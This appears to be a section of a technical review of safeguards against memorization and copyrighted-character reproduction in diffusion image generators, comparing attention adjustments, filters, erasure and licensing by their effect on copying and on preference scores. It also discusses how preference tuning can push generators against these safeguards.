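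### Changing how the generator reads the prompt

Two methods from late 2026 weaken near copies by adjusting cross-attention during generation. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe that a near copy can depend on a few tokens in the caption, so they spread the generator's attention from each token to its neighbors in the first denoising steps. Throughout generation, they also double the weight on the prompt's words and cut the weight on the blank tokens, which fill the rest of the input, to a tenth.

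In a test on captions known to trigger copies, this reduced the average SSCD similarity to the training image from 0.547 to 0.209. On DeepFloyd IF, a different kind of diffusion model, the number of images that matched memorized layouts fell from 56 to 29 out of 144.

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, act on a smaller part of the network. Each cross-attention layer has several heads, which process the prompt in parallel. For captions that trigger copies, a few heads in the first four layers respond unusually strongly to the prompt. The researchers find the three strongest in each of those layers and subtract the part of their output that the prompt adds. Similarity fell from 0.512 to 0.158 on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Applying the method to all 16 layers lowered it to 0.069, but the images matched their prompts far less well.

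These methods aim to stop a model from copying particular pictures, not from depicting characters or faces. Like RADS, they can replace a copied picture with a new one of the same subject. In one example from Joo and colleagues, that subject is the actor Emma Watson as Belle.

### Filters and licenses

A service can also block prompts or finished images, but prompt filters are crude. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models* that Midjourney banned the word "Afghan" to stop its model from reproducing *Afghan Girl*, a famous photograph. Such a ban also blocks requests for Afghan food or carpets, but not prompts that describe the photograph without using the word.

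Checking the finished image doesn't depend on the prompt, so it suits prompts that don't name a character. But the service needs a detector that can tell protected characters from similar original ones. The detector in Sony's test seemed to raise many false alarms, so blocking every image it flagged could remove many harmless ones.

Preference tuning can also let many more images of a protected character past a filter. Suppose a filter catches 86% of images of Mario, roughly the rate for Sony's detector, never blocks a generic plumber, and makes the generator try again after each block. If the generator draws Mario 40% of the time, he appears in 8.5% of the images users receive. If tuning has raised the generator's rate to 97%, he appears in 82%, because most new attempts produce him again.

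A filter applied before people rate outputs, like Midjourney's block on videos, keeps votes for outputs showing Mario out of the preference data. If the filter acts only on the finished product, tuning can keep pushing the generator toward images that the filter must then block.

Because licensing lets a model lawfully keep generating a character, a license like the one Disney planned to give OpenAI should not lower preference scores and might even raise them. Such a license covers only the owner's characters and the uses the owner allows, so a company would still need other safeguards for unlicensed characters and for actors' faces.

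### What safeguards cost in preference scores

The table lists each safeguard's effect on reproduction and any score that reflects human taste. The reductions come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The last column shows whether each safeguard addresses raters' preferences, the reward model, tuning, or the lawfulness of what users receive.

| Safeguard | Effect on reproduction | Cost in a preference or aesthetic score | Link |
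|---|---|---|---|
| Concept erasure (UCE, celebrities by name) | 89.7% to 0.3% of images | Not measured in this test | Tuning, by leaving it less to amplify |
| Negative prompt | 66.9% to 11.1% recognized | Aesthetic score 5.30 to 5.10 | Lawfulness |
| Computed substitutes | 66.9% to 6.0% recognized | Aesthetic score 5.30 to 5.18 | Lawfulness |
| PREGen (Playground v2.5, names) | 39.3 to 3.3 characters out of 50 | Not reported | Lawfulness |
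| Chain-of-thought prompt | 41.4% to 9.6% very similar | Noticeably lower aesthetic scores | Lawfulness |
| Attention smoothing | Similarity 0.547 to 0.209 | ImageReward 0.059 to −0.258 | Lawfulness, for near copies |
| Attention-head suppression | Similarity 0.512 to 0.158 | Not reported, though fit with the prompt fell | Lawfulness, for near copies |
| Output filter | Depends on the detector | Unknown | Lawfulness, or raters and reward model if applied before voting |
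| License | None | Probably none | Lawfulness |

Computed substitutes lower the aesthetic score by only 0.12 points, but that score is based on the picture alone, so it doesn't measure whether a user who asked for Mickey Mouse got him. PickScore and ImageReward also take the prompt as input, and would probably penalize an unfamiliar mouse more heavily when the prompt names Mickey. When the prompt doesn't name him, this penalty should be small unless the reward model gives known characters higher scores.

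Moon and colleagues' benchmark uses PickScore and ImageReward, but on general captions unrelated to the erased concept. The scores show whether erasure damages the generator as a whole, much as Kowalczuk and colleagues' rankings did for near copies. They don't show how much a developer would gain by restoring the erased character.

Attention smoothing caused the clearest loss, lowering the average ImageReward score by 0.32. If that gap is treated as a reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model, raters would prefer the original images about 58% of the time. That advantage is modest in any one vote, but with β at 0.1 the ideal tuned model would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring kind of image by about 24.

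Some settings reduce similarity with a smaller loss in score. In a variant that kept total attention constant and spread it evenly among the prompt's words, similarity fell from 0.547 to 0.356, while ImageReward fell only from 0.059 to 0.045. Joo and colleagues also tried applying the full method only when a detector flagged a prompt as likely to produce a copy. The average score on normal prompts then fell by just 0.0065, but similarity on the memorized captions fell only to 0.348.

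Results from Reißinger and colleagues give another reason to expect tuning to work against safeguards. Among captions with chain-of-thought instructions, those that produced closer matches to training pictures tended to get higher aesthetic scores, with a correlation of 0.49. Without the instructions, the correlation was 0.14. The instructions may make some pictures both less similar to training pictures and less attractive. If so, tuning on the aesthetic score would favor the pictures they affected least.

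How easily tuning could undo a safeguard depends on where the safeguard acts. Erasure changes the generator's weights, so later tuning can reverse it directly. Tuning can't delete a rewritten prompt or an adjusted attention layer, because these are outside the weights. But if the developer tunes the generator with such a safeguard on, the weights may change to compensate. If the safeguard is off during tuning, it then has to work on a generator that may draw the character more often than the one in the original test. A company could also weaken a safeguard that lowers its generator's score on a public leaderboard.

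Changing the incentive would reduce this pressure. Developers could instruct raters to mark down characters that the prompt didn't request, correct the reward model's scores, or use a reward that penalizes copying, as in Shi and colleagues' experiment. A safeguard would then raise the reward instead of lowering it. No published test appears to combine such a reward with concept erasure and check whether the character stays erased.
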